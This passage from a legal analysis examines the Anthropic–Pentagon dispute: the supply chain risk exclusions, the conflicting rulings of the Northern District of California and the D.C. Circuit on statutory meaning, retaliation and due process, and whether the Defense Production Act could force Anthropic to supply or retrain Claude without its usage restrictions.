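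The demand to drop the ban for everyone is harder to classify, because a usage policy mostly governs what customers do. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out. The Court thought the condition regulated conduct rather than speech and left the law schools free to criticise the military. A government lawyer could argue that allowing customers to use software is also conduct. Anthropic would answer that its policy expresses its values, but a court might not accept that every business rule with a moral purpose is speech.

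The "woke AI" order falls between these cases. It covers models that the government buys, but a developer that trains one model for everyone may change the answers all its customers get in order to win a federal contract. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on abortion counselling in a federally funded family planning programme, partly because clinics could still offer it through separate programmes. A developer can use this reasoning to argue that it should be allowed to meet the government's conditions in a separate version of its model.

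Whether a developer can meet the government's terms and leave its commercial product unchanged depends in practice on the cost of a second version. Writing different standing instructions costs little, but training another frontier model is extremely expensive. If that expense led the developer to change its commercial product too, the condition probably wouldn't be unconstitutional for that reason by itself, since the government would still be choosing what it buys. The developer would have a stronger case if officials refused a separate version that met all their requirements, because they would then be using the contract to change what everyone else gets.

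## May a government blacklist a developer that refuses its terms?

Neither statute Hegseth used lets the government blacklist a company merely for refusing a contract term. He had to find that using Anthropic's products created a supply chain risk. Lin held that an open refusal to change a contract was not evidence of such a risk. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute were enough to show one.

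The government ordinarily excludes a contractor through debarment, which bars it from new contracts across the federal government, often for three years. Agencies debar companies for reasons such as fraud and serious breaches of contract. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and the rules forbid using debarment as punishment. The department could also have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through normal procurement, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* pointed out, but it chose two statutes written for threats to computer systems.

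### Section 3252 and Section 4713 side by side

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It passed Section 4713 in 2018, the year after federal agencies were told to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense and a few other defence officials | The head of any executive agency |
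| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| The resulting harm | Spying, denial, disruption or anything else that would "degrade" the system | Spying, denial, disruption or anything else that would "manipulate" how the product works |
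| What it covers | National security systems and items bought for them | Information technology in general |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus a "significant" supply chain risk |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Where to challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

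Section 4713 could cover a company that Section 3252 does not, because a company can be "any person" without being an adversary and can manipulate a product without making it worse. National Law Review reported that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Section 4713 from the narrower Section 3252.

The procedures also differ. Under Section 4713, an agency head normally needs a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The agency must then notify the supplier and consider its reply before deciding. Hegseth skipped the advance notice by declaring the matter urgent.

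Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges to Section 4713 exclusions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

### The ban on unrelated business

Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic went beyond both statutes. Taken literally, it barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers.

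Just Security described Section 3252 as a power tailored to protect the military's most sensitive systems, and said Hegseth's statements went far beyond it. The government's lawyers did not defend the ban, and asked Lin to assume Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order the ban.

Lin refused because Hegseth had issued the ban himself, in unqualified terms and with immediate effect, and several law firms had warned their clients about dealing with Anthropic. The department could also have enforced the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Lin therefore ruled the ban unlawful, and the later decision in Washington did not revive it.

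### Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking?

The First Amendment forbids retaliation, which is government punishment for speech the Constitution protects. To win, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech.

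The government argued instead that the case involved only a contract dispute, not speech. Lin rejected this, partly because of Janus v. AFSCME (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining with the state as speech on matters of great public concern. Anthropic had publicly discussed how far the government should be able to use AI for surveillance and killing, which Lin considered plainly a matter of public concern.

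Lin's evidence of motive was mixed. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. But Hegseth's post also complained about the company's terms of service and its supposed veto, so he may have meant the refusal itself.

Michael's memo was better evidence for Anthropic, because he counted the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk. Statements to the press cannot change how a model works, so it is hard to see why he included them in a technical risk assessment unless officials objected to what Anthropic was saying.

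The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this, because the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also took the government's fear of secret changes to Claude as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the department's terms.

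The government's best reply was that Amodei had been calling for AI safety for years, but it punished his company only after Anthropic refused to drop the two bans. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned the retaliation claim as early as March. It is difficult to tell whether the government was punishing the refusal or the criticism, because Anthropic refused and criticised the government at the same time. No comparable developer had refused quietly, so nobody can check how the department would have treated one.

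### Was the government acting as a buyer?

Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as a buyer in responding to a contractor's speech, as the Supreme Court did in Umbehr, a case about a rubbish collector. They weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well.

Lin thought this test did not apply. The government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and tried to cut it off from private customers, which is much more than managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test, because these measures went far beyond the risk they were supposed to address.

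Lin's concern was evident at the hearing, where she asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin thought the Supreme Court had settled the question long ago, because criticism of the government is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

If the department had simply ended its own agreement with Anthropic, the lenient test would have applied and the government would have had a much better case.

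### The missing warning

Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to give due process before it takes away certain interests. Damage to a person's reputation usually doesn't trigger this requirement unless the person also loses a legal right or status.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on Wisconsin v. Constantineau (1971). A Wisconsin law allowed officials to post the names of people who drank too much and made it illegal to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the person named should have had a chance to object first. The government had likewise given Anthropic a damaging public label, and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work.

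Lin also cited Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The department had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court said the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it, unless there was a particular need for urgency.

In Anthropic's case, a warning might have corrected the mistake in Michael's memo about the company's access to deployed models.

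The government said that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. That may be enough in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a hearing. But Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Although replacing a model takes time even in an emergency, it is hard to believe that the government had no time to write to Anthropic first.

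### Why an open refusal wasn't sabotage

Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. Lin disagreed because the statute concerns an adversary's covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months.

The department's own 2012 instructions supported her, describing the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that argues about contract terms doesn't resemble any of these.

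The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might turn to sabotage because it had not got its way. Lin found no reason in the record to expect this. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the limits in Section 3252 would be meaningless, because the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

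Thayer objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for military planners. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic was an adversary who might commit sabotage, which the statute requires.

### Less intrusive measures

Section 3252 also required Hegseth to find that nothing less intrusive would work. He wrote that nothing would, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires.

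The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and remove it from military systems with Anthropic's help. The government answered that a subcontractor could still bring Claude back. That concern was reasonable because the department had always used Claude through other companies' platforms, but Michael never mentioned it in his memo.

Lin's reply was not completely convincing either. She cited a rule that limits subcontracts above $45,000, but it applies only to companies that an agency has excluded or is trying to exclude, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. Writing a ban on Claude into the department's new contracts was probably a better alternative.

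The department also broke its own procedure. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such work after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation.

### A conclusion in search of reasons

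The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Agencies have to give their real reasons. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census because its explanation seemed contrived.

Lin saw the same problem here. Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on a Friday, and Michael produced the reasons the following Monday. The reasons then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates.

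She also ruled that nine agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority when they cut ties with Anthropic. The same claim failed against five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because it was unclear whether they had made final decisions.

### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power under the constitution or any statute to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the government on this claim. The company had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing, and a claim that a president has exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim.

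Lin stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and they had given no warning, but she did not hold that a president can never tell agencies to stop using a supplier. A future president's order might survive if it had a genuine security reason and followed a fair procedure.

She also described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction had not required the department to use Claude or prevented it from switching to another developer. After her August judgment, it could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

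### The April order in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had already shown more sympathy for the government in April, when it refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the harm of suspending the exclusion, which would have meant judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

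The order called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the exclusion, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin had found two weeks earlier that the government was probably punishing speech, so the courts already seemed to disagree about motive.

But the April order did not settle whether the exclusion was legal. A court can refuse to suspend a decision during a war and later find that decision unlawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who was on the panel that refused the suspension, voted in September to rule for Anthropic.

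### How training became "manipulation"

Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk covered by Section 4713, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The main question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic's training can stop its model, Claude, from performing certain tasks, and the majority held that this amounts to manipulating the model's design and operation, National Law Review reported. Since the statute covers "any person", the department didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

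Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition show that "manipulate" must also involve a bad motive. Lawyers often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and doesn't always imply bad intent. It read the statute as concerning what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

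The department also didn't have to prove that Anthropic had interfered with Claude. The statute covers risks, so the reasonable fear that Katsas described was enough.

The majority is right that Congress chose broader words in Section 4713 than in Section 3252, but it is odd to call ordinary product design manipulation. Volkswagen manipulated its diesel cars by installing software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Few people would say that a carmaker manipulates a car by fitting a speed limiter and describing it in the manual, although the limiter also changes what the car does.

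The Volkswagen case also shows why the department might not trust its own tests. A product can pass every test and behave differently afterwards, and a large AI model is harder to inspect than a car's software. Bloomberg reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But OpenAI's and Google's models are also black boxes, so this can't by itself explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

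The majority's argument also fits the two bans that started the dispute poorly, because they were only contract terms. The ruling depends on the fear that Anthropic would build its objections into a future version of Claude.

### Refusing a term and criticising the government

The majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it thought the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. On this view, Anthropic's refusal was a business decision, and explaining it in public did not turn it into protected speech.

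Suppose a city asks a builder to work at night, and the builder refuses and holds a press conference about tired workers. The city can hire someone else. If the press conference gave the builder a right to the job, any contractor could protect itself from being replaced by criticising its customer.

Michael's complaints about the press are harder to explain this way. A defender of the ruling could say officials read Anthropic's statements as evidence of how it would behave. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to use speech as evidence of intent, for example in Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993), which concerned longer sentences for racially motivated crimes. But Amodei had publicly accepted the department's authority over military decisions, so his criticism was weak evidence that he would secretly sabotage its software.

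### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had misread Section 4713. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but its summary probably omits a "not", since that argument contradicts her own words and would give her little reason to dissent.

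Her distinction has a good practical basis. A buyer that knows about a restriction can negotiate, plan around it or buy something else, but it can't do any of this about a hidden fault, so it might need an emergency power to exclude the supplier. Section 4713 is much easier to justify as protection against dangers that ordinary purchasing can't deal with.

The majority's best answer is that even if a supplier is honest about its current restrictions, the customer still doesn't know what a future model will refuse to do. A sincere supplier might also interpret "mass surveillance" more broadly than its customer does. But a company that has announced its objections, negotiated over them and offered to leave has given its customer more warning than most suppliers do.

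The majority's reading could affect other developers. OpenAI kept control of its safety features in its agreement with the department, so it too can train a model to refuse lawful requests or use filters to block them. An agency would still have to find a significant risk and rule out less intrusive measures before excluding it. But if training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, almost every major developer does something that could support an exclusion, and who is excluded would depend largely on which developers the agency trusts.

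### Where the rulings conflict

Both rulings can be in force because they concern different government actions:

- The department may keep Claude off its own systems and out of contractors' work for it under Section 4713.
- It may not rely on its designation under Section 3252 or on Hegseth's wider ban.
- Contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the department.
- Other agencies may not carry out Trump's order, but they may choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

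Lin and the majority were interpreting different wording, so their disagreement about the definition of a supply chain risk is not a direct conflict. Anthropic's conduct could fit "any person may manipulate" without fitting "an adversary may sabotage".

The two courts' constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process, while the D.C. Circuit majority rejected both claims. They may have differed because Lin was judging a package that included the government-wide order and the ban on unrelated business, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion. The government could have punished Anthropic with the broad measures and still had a genuine security reason for the narrow one.

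But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the department relied largely on Michael's memo for each. The courts looked at much the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about why he had acted. Neither court has to follow the other, because the Ninth Circuit reviews Lin's rulings. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with her about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

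### The request for a rehearing

A federal appeals court rarely rehears a case with all its judges. A majority of the active judges must vote to do so, usually because the panel's decision conflicts with an earlier ruling or raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic therefore needs to show more than an error by two judges.

Anthropic's due process claim offers one route. Five weeks before ruling against Anthropic, the same court held in Hesai that advance notice was required. On 19 August, the day after that decision, Anthropic alerted the panel to a new ruling, almost certainly Hesai. Other judges may want to know why a Chinese company should have received a warning when an American one did not.

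The government can answer that Congress allowed urgent exclusions under Section 4713 and gave suppliers a chance to respond later. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider and had received the department's decision by 4 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court then combined two petitions from Anthropic and denied both. But a later hearing is less useful if officials have already committed themselves in public, as Hegseth did when he called his decision "final".

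The meaning of "manipulate" is probably the better candidate for a question of exceptional importance. The head of any agency can use Section 4713, and almost all modern software contains limits its maker chose. Under the majority's reading, an agency that dislikes a published limit could treat it as a security risk. The government's best response is that the other required findings prevent abuse and judges should be slow to second-guess the military about its own systems. That response would be more reassuring if the department had explained which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work.

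### What exclusion does not require

An exclusion under Section 4713 does not order Anthropic to change Claude. The company can keep both use restrictions, train its models as before, and sell them to customers outside the department's supply chain. It pays no fine, and no court can hold it in contempt for keeping the restrictions.

The legal duties fall on companies other than the developer. A defence contractor that built a planning tool around Claude has to replace the model before using the tool in its work for the department, even if the contractor had no part in the dispute.

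Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by billions of dollars. The surviving exclusion could still cost it a lot, but should cost less than all the measures together because contractors can keep using Claude for their other work.

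Dropping the bans would not automatically end the exclusion. Agencies must review their Section 4713 decisions every year, but the department could decide that it still did not trust Anthropic.

The exclusion also doesn't give the department what it originally wanted, Claude without the two restrictions. The department can buy a similar model from another developer, but to get Claude on those terms it needs Anthropic's agreement or a legal power to make the company supply it.

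## Can the Defense Production Act force a developer to supply a model without restrictions?

The Defense Production Act almost certainly lets the government put its orders for an existing AI model ahead of other customers' orders. It is a close question whether the Act also lets the government cancel the model's usage policy. The Act probably doesn't authorize an order to train a new model without certain refusals. No court has ruled on any of these questions, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic.

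### Is the Act in force?

The Act was in force when Hegseth made his threat and was still in force in early December 2026. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by Congress's own research staff. The latest renewals have been short:

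- The powers lapsed in October 2025. In November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explained.
- The annual defence bill passed in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).
- A stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that it became law on 2 September.

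The September extension, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence that replaces one date with another. The two earlier renewals also seem to have changed only the date, and none of the three appears to mention AI.

The Act could lapse again. Defense Daily reported in *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* that Congress still had no agreement on next year's spending as the December deadline approached. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Agencies can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. A developer without such a contract would face little risk of compulsion under the Act until Congress renewed it.

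A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would make bigger changes. It would let the President use the compulsory powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, and extend the DPA to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. In June, Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, while Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed only extending the DPA to 2031.

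The emergency requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Presidents renew national emergencies year after year, and dozens are in force at any time. A president who wanted to order a model from Anthropic might find an existing emergency that fit or declare a new one.

The same committee rejected an amendment aimed at the Anthropic dispute. Representative Sam Liccardo offered it on 4 March to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. It lost by 16 votes to 25, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). As Nextgov describes it, the amendment would not have changed the power to compel supply.

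### What the Act lets a president order

The compulsory powers are in Title I of the Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511. Under the priority power, the President can require a company to perform a defence contract before its other contracts. To secure that priority, he can also require the company to accept the contract, if he finds the company "capable" of doing the work. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government can't use this power to force an engineer to stay in a job.

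The allocation power lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. An allocation can reserve part of a factory's capacity for defence orders, or move goods from one use to another. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

Title I requires the President to find a material "scarce and critical" only when the government wants to control how the material is distributed across the civilian market. Hegseth would not have needed that finding to place a priority order for Claude. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, as a further condition on any use of Title I.

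A person who wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but the prison term could worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that defied the court would be in contempt.

Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This section does not expire with the rest of the Act. In Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, and the manufacturer said military work had delayed them. A federal appeals court held that the protection could apply even where officials had asked for priority informally.

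Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, has noted that Congress gave the President the power to requisition property in 1950 but let it expire in 1953. Under the current Act, the government can order Anthropic to sell Claude but can't seize the model's weights.

### How a rated order for Claude would work

The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods, under regulations at 15 C.F.R. Part 700, and has authorised the Department of Defense to place rated orders itself. The Department of Defense places roughly 300,000 of these a year. Most carry a "DO" rating, which gives them priority over unrated orders. Orders for a few of the highest-priority programmes carry a "DX" rating, which gives them priority over DO orders too.

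A rated order for Claude Gov would need a rating, a delivery date, an authorised official's signature, and a standard statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. The department could send the order directly to Anthropic or to a company such as Palantir, which would then have to pass the rating on to any supplier whose product it needed, including Anthropic.

Anthropic would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, whereas Hegseth gave Amodei three days. Only orders for emergency preparedness can require an answer sooner than the 10- and 15-day limits.

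The general rule is that a supplier must accept. It must turn down a delivery date it can't meet, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can. The regulations also let a supplier reject a rated order in a few situations. Two of them matter for an AI developer:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

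These exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department could tell Anthropic to accept the order anyway. That would remove the protection in the regulations, but Commerce can't give itself more power than the statute grants.

Anthropic could ask Commerce for an exemption and appeal if it said no. It would normally have to obey the order while it waited.

### Supplying the existing model first

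The department would have its strongest case if it demanded priority over other customers for Claude Gov, on the existing terms. Anthropic already supplies the model, and military use plainly counts as national defence. The company could object only that it lacked the capacity or had earlier rated orders to fill.

But a priority order would have given the department almost nothing. The Act was written for steel, aircraft parts and other goods that run short, where delivering to one customer can delay another. A developer can supply a copy of a model to one customer without leaving fewer for others. Priority could matter for the computers that run a model or the engineers who support it, but the department already had Claude Gov and was not complaining about delays.

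A priority order would be more useful to a government that feared a developer was about to leave. The order could require the company to keep delivering new versions or technical support while the military found a replacement. The Act is an obvious way to carry out Trump's threat to make Anthropic cooperate during the phase-out.

### Supplying it without the usage policy

Hegseth wanted the existing model without the two bans. Anthropic could neither enforce its usage policy in Claude Gov nor see how the department used the model, so the department could have ignored the bans without an order. An order would have given it legal cover, and officials and contractors wouldn't have had to break an agreement.

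The fullest legal analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), came from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, the day after the threat. He argued that the answer depends on what counts as the product. If the product is the model alone, the department would be ordering something Anthropic already sells, on different contract terms. If the product includes the usage policy, a model without that policy would be a new product, and the statute doesn't clearly allow the department to order one. He thought the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways".

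Most other legal commentators criticized the threat or were cautious about it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) reprinted part of Rozenshtein's article and asked readers for credible opposing views. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Pentagon's threats an executive overstep. The best arguments for the government have to come mainly from the text of the law.

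The statute gives the government two possible arguments. The President can order work from anyone "capable" of it, and Anthropic was capable of supplying Claude without the two clauses. He can also allocate goods "upon such conditions" as he chooses, and removing a usage policy might be one of those conditions.

Anthropic would answer that the power to make a company accept an order exists to give the government priority over other customers. Removing a ban on using Claude for surveillance doesn't give the department that priority. The allocation power is for dividing resources between users, and the department already had its share of Claude and wanted permission to do more with it.

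The regulations also help Anthropic. A usage policy looks like one of a seller's "regularly established terms", because customers have to accept it before they buy. The regulations also forbid suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated orders, a rule that makes sense only if suppliers otherwise keep their ordinary terms.

The government could argue that "terms of sale or payment" means commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery. Suppose a truck maker's contracts forbade all buyers from carrying ammunition in its trucks. If that clause survived a rated order, the army could not use the trucks in a war, and any supplier could escape the Act by writing a similar clause. A court would be reluctant to read the Act that way, because its purpose is to arm the country.

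The government could also argue that Anthropic's terms were not "regularly established." Claude Gov came with an addendum that permitted uses forbidden to civilian customers, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to give up more. But the two bans never changed. They applied to the department from the beginning and to other customers too, so they fit that description better than the clauses Anthropic was willing to give up.

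Anthropic has the better argument against an ordinary rated order, because the department would be refusing terms that other buyers accept. The government's position would improve if Commerce directed the company to accept the order. A court would then have to decide, based on the statute alone, whether the power to prioritize orders includes the power to change their terms.

### Training a new model without certain refusals

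An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein thought a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model with fewer contract terms does. If it is a new product, the exception for items "not supplied" would apply, since Anthropic has never sold a Claude trained to guide weapons without human control.

The government could reply that it was ordering a service. Rozenshtein noted that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Anthropic also fine-tunes models (trains them further) for national security customers, so the government could argue that removing another refusal is the same service.

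The pandemic provides a partial precedent. In March 2020 Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. The government then placed a rated contract for 30,000 of them. But General Motors had agreed to build ventilators with a specialist company before Trump's order, so it had no reason to test in court whether he could force it to make a new product.

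Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, as Rozenshtein suggested. It requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to reject a plan to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Deciding what a leading AI model will and won't refuse is arguably a power of that importance, and Congress wrote the Act decades before such models existed.

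That argument may not succeed. In a separate opinion in 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security, where presidents usually have more discretion. An order covering a single military version of Claude would also be less significant than a rule for the whole industry.

The practical problems may be worse than the legal ones. A rated order needs a delivery date, and a developer can't always predict when training will produce the behaviour a customer wants. The order would also have to define success. That is easier for a ventilator, which must deliver a certain volume of air, than for a model that must never wrongly refuse a lawful military request and still be careful about everything else. If the new model performed badly, the department might not be able to tell whether its unwilling supplier had tried and failed or hadn't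 tried very hard.

The government couldn't make particular people do the work either, because the Act exempts employment contracts. If the few researchers who understood the training process resigned, Anthropic could tell a court that it could no longer fill the order. An order to retrain the model would also raise free speech objections that an order to ship boots or steel wouldn't.

### Agent Orange

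The military has used the Act before to buy a herbicide made to its own design, which American forces sprayed over Vietnam to destroy forests and crops. The suppliers later bore costs as a result, as the Supreme Court recounted in Hercules v. United States (1996).

Between 1964 and 1968, the U.S. government bought Agent Orange under Defense Production Act contracts with several chemical companies, including Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson. The military prescribed the formula, gave detailed manufacturing instructions, and required the drums to be marked only with a three-inch orange band.

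Some of the herbicide contained dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of manufacture. In the late 1970s veterans began suing the makers over cancers and other illnesses. Seven companies settled for $180 million in 1984, just before trial. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and Thompson about $3.1 million.

The two companies then asked the government to pay them back. They said it had forced them to produce Agent Orange under threat of civil and criminal penalties, dictated the specifications, and known more than they did about the hazards. In their view, a government that does all this implicitly promises to cover the supplier's losses.

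The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. A customer who supplies a specification promises that the product can be made that way, but doesn't promise to cover the supplier's costs if outsiders later sue. The companies also relied on the liability protection now in § 4557, but the Court said that it provides "immunity, not indemnity". A supplier can use it as a defence when sued, but not to recover its costs from the government.

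The claims of veterans who had refused the settlement failed because the makers had followed government specifications, so the companies that settled might have won if they had kept fighting the case. A small company facing thousands of plaintiffs may not be able to take that risk.

The case helps the government in one respect, because it shows that the military can buy a product made to a military formula under the Act and can keep information the manufacturer might want to include off the container. Among the older cases, this is about the closest to an order to remove a safety feature.

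But the Supreme Court never decided whether the companies could have refused. The companies had signed contracts, and Agent Orange was a mixture of two weedkillers already in commercial use. Mixing known ingredients in a new proportion is a much smaller step than training an AI model to do something its maker tried to train it not to do.

Suppose the government compelled Anthropic to supply Claude for an autonomous weapon, and the weapon killed civilians by mistake. If the victims' families sued, Anthropic could raise § 4557 as a defense. It might also rely on Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), which protects contractors that follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn of dangers they know about. Anthropic's repeated warnings about reliability would support that defense. After Hercules, though, it should not expect the government to pay its legal fees or reimburse a settlement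 unless the contract requires it.

### Would Anthropic be paid?

A rated order is still a purchase, so the government would have to pay for what it received. The regulations bar suppliers from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The existing price of Claude Gov would be the natural starting point for pricing such an order.

The missing permission is harder to price. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so that use has no market price. A court could look at what OpenAI charged the department under its "all lawful purposes" agreement. There is no comparable price for a retrained model, and the parties would have to negotiate one that covered the cost of training.

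The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. An order that made Anthropic hand over secret training methods might therefore entitle the company to more than the contract price.

Compensation would probably not cover the losses Anthropic cared about most. Courts usually award the market value of the property and exclude knock-on losses, such as employees who quit in protest or customers who stop trusting the company. Anthropic's other customers would not recover their losses either. In Omnia Commercial v. United States (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate during the First World War, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation.

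A right to compensation would not let Anthropic refuse an otherwise lawful order either, because the constitutional remedy for a taking is normally money.

### What if the Act doesn't reach that far?

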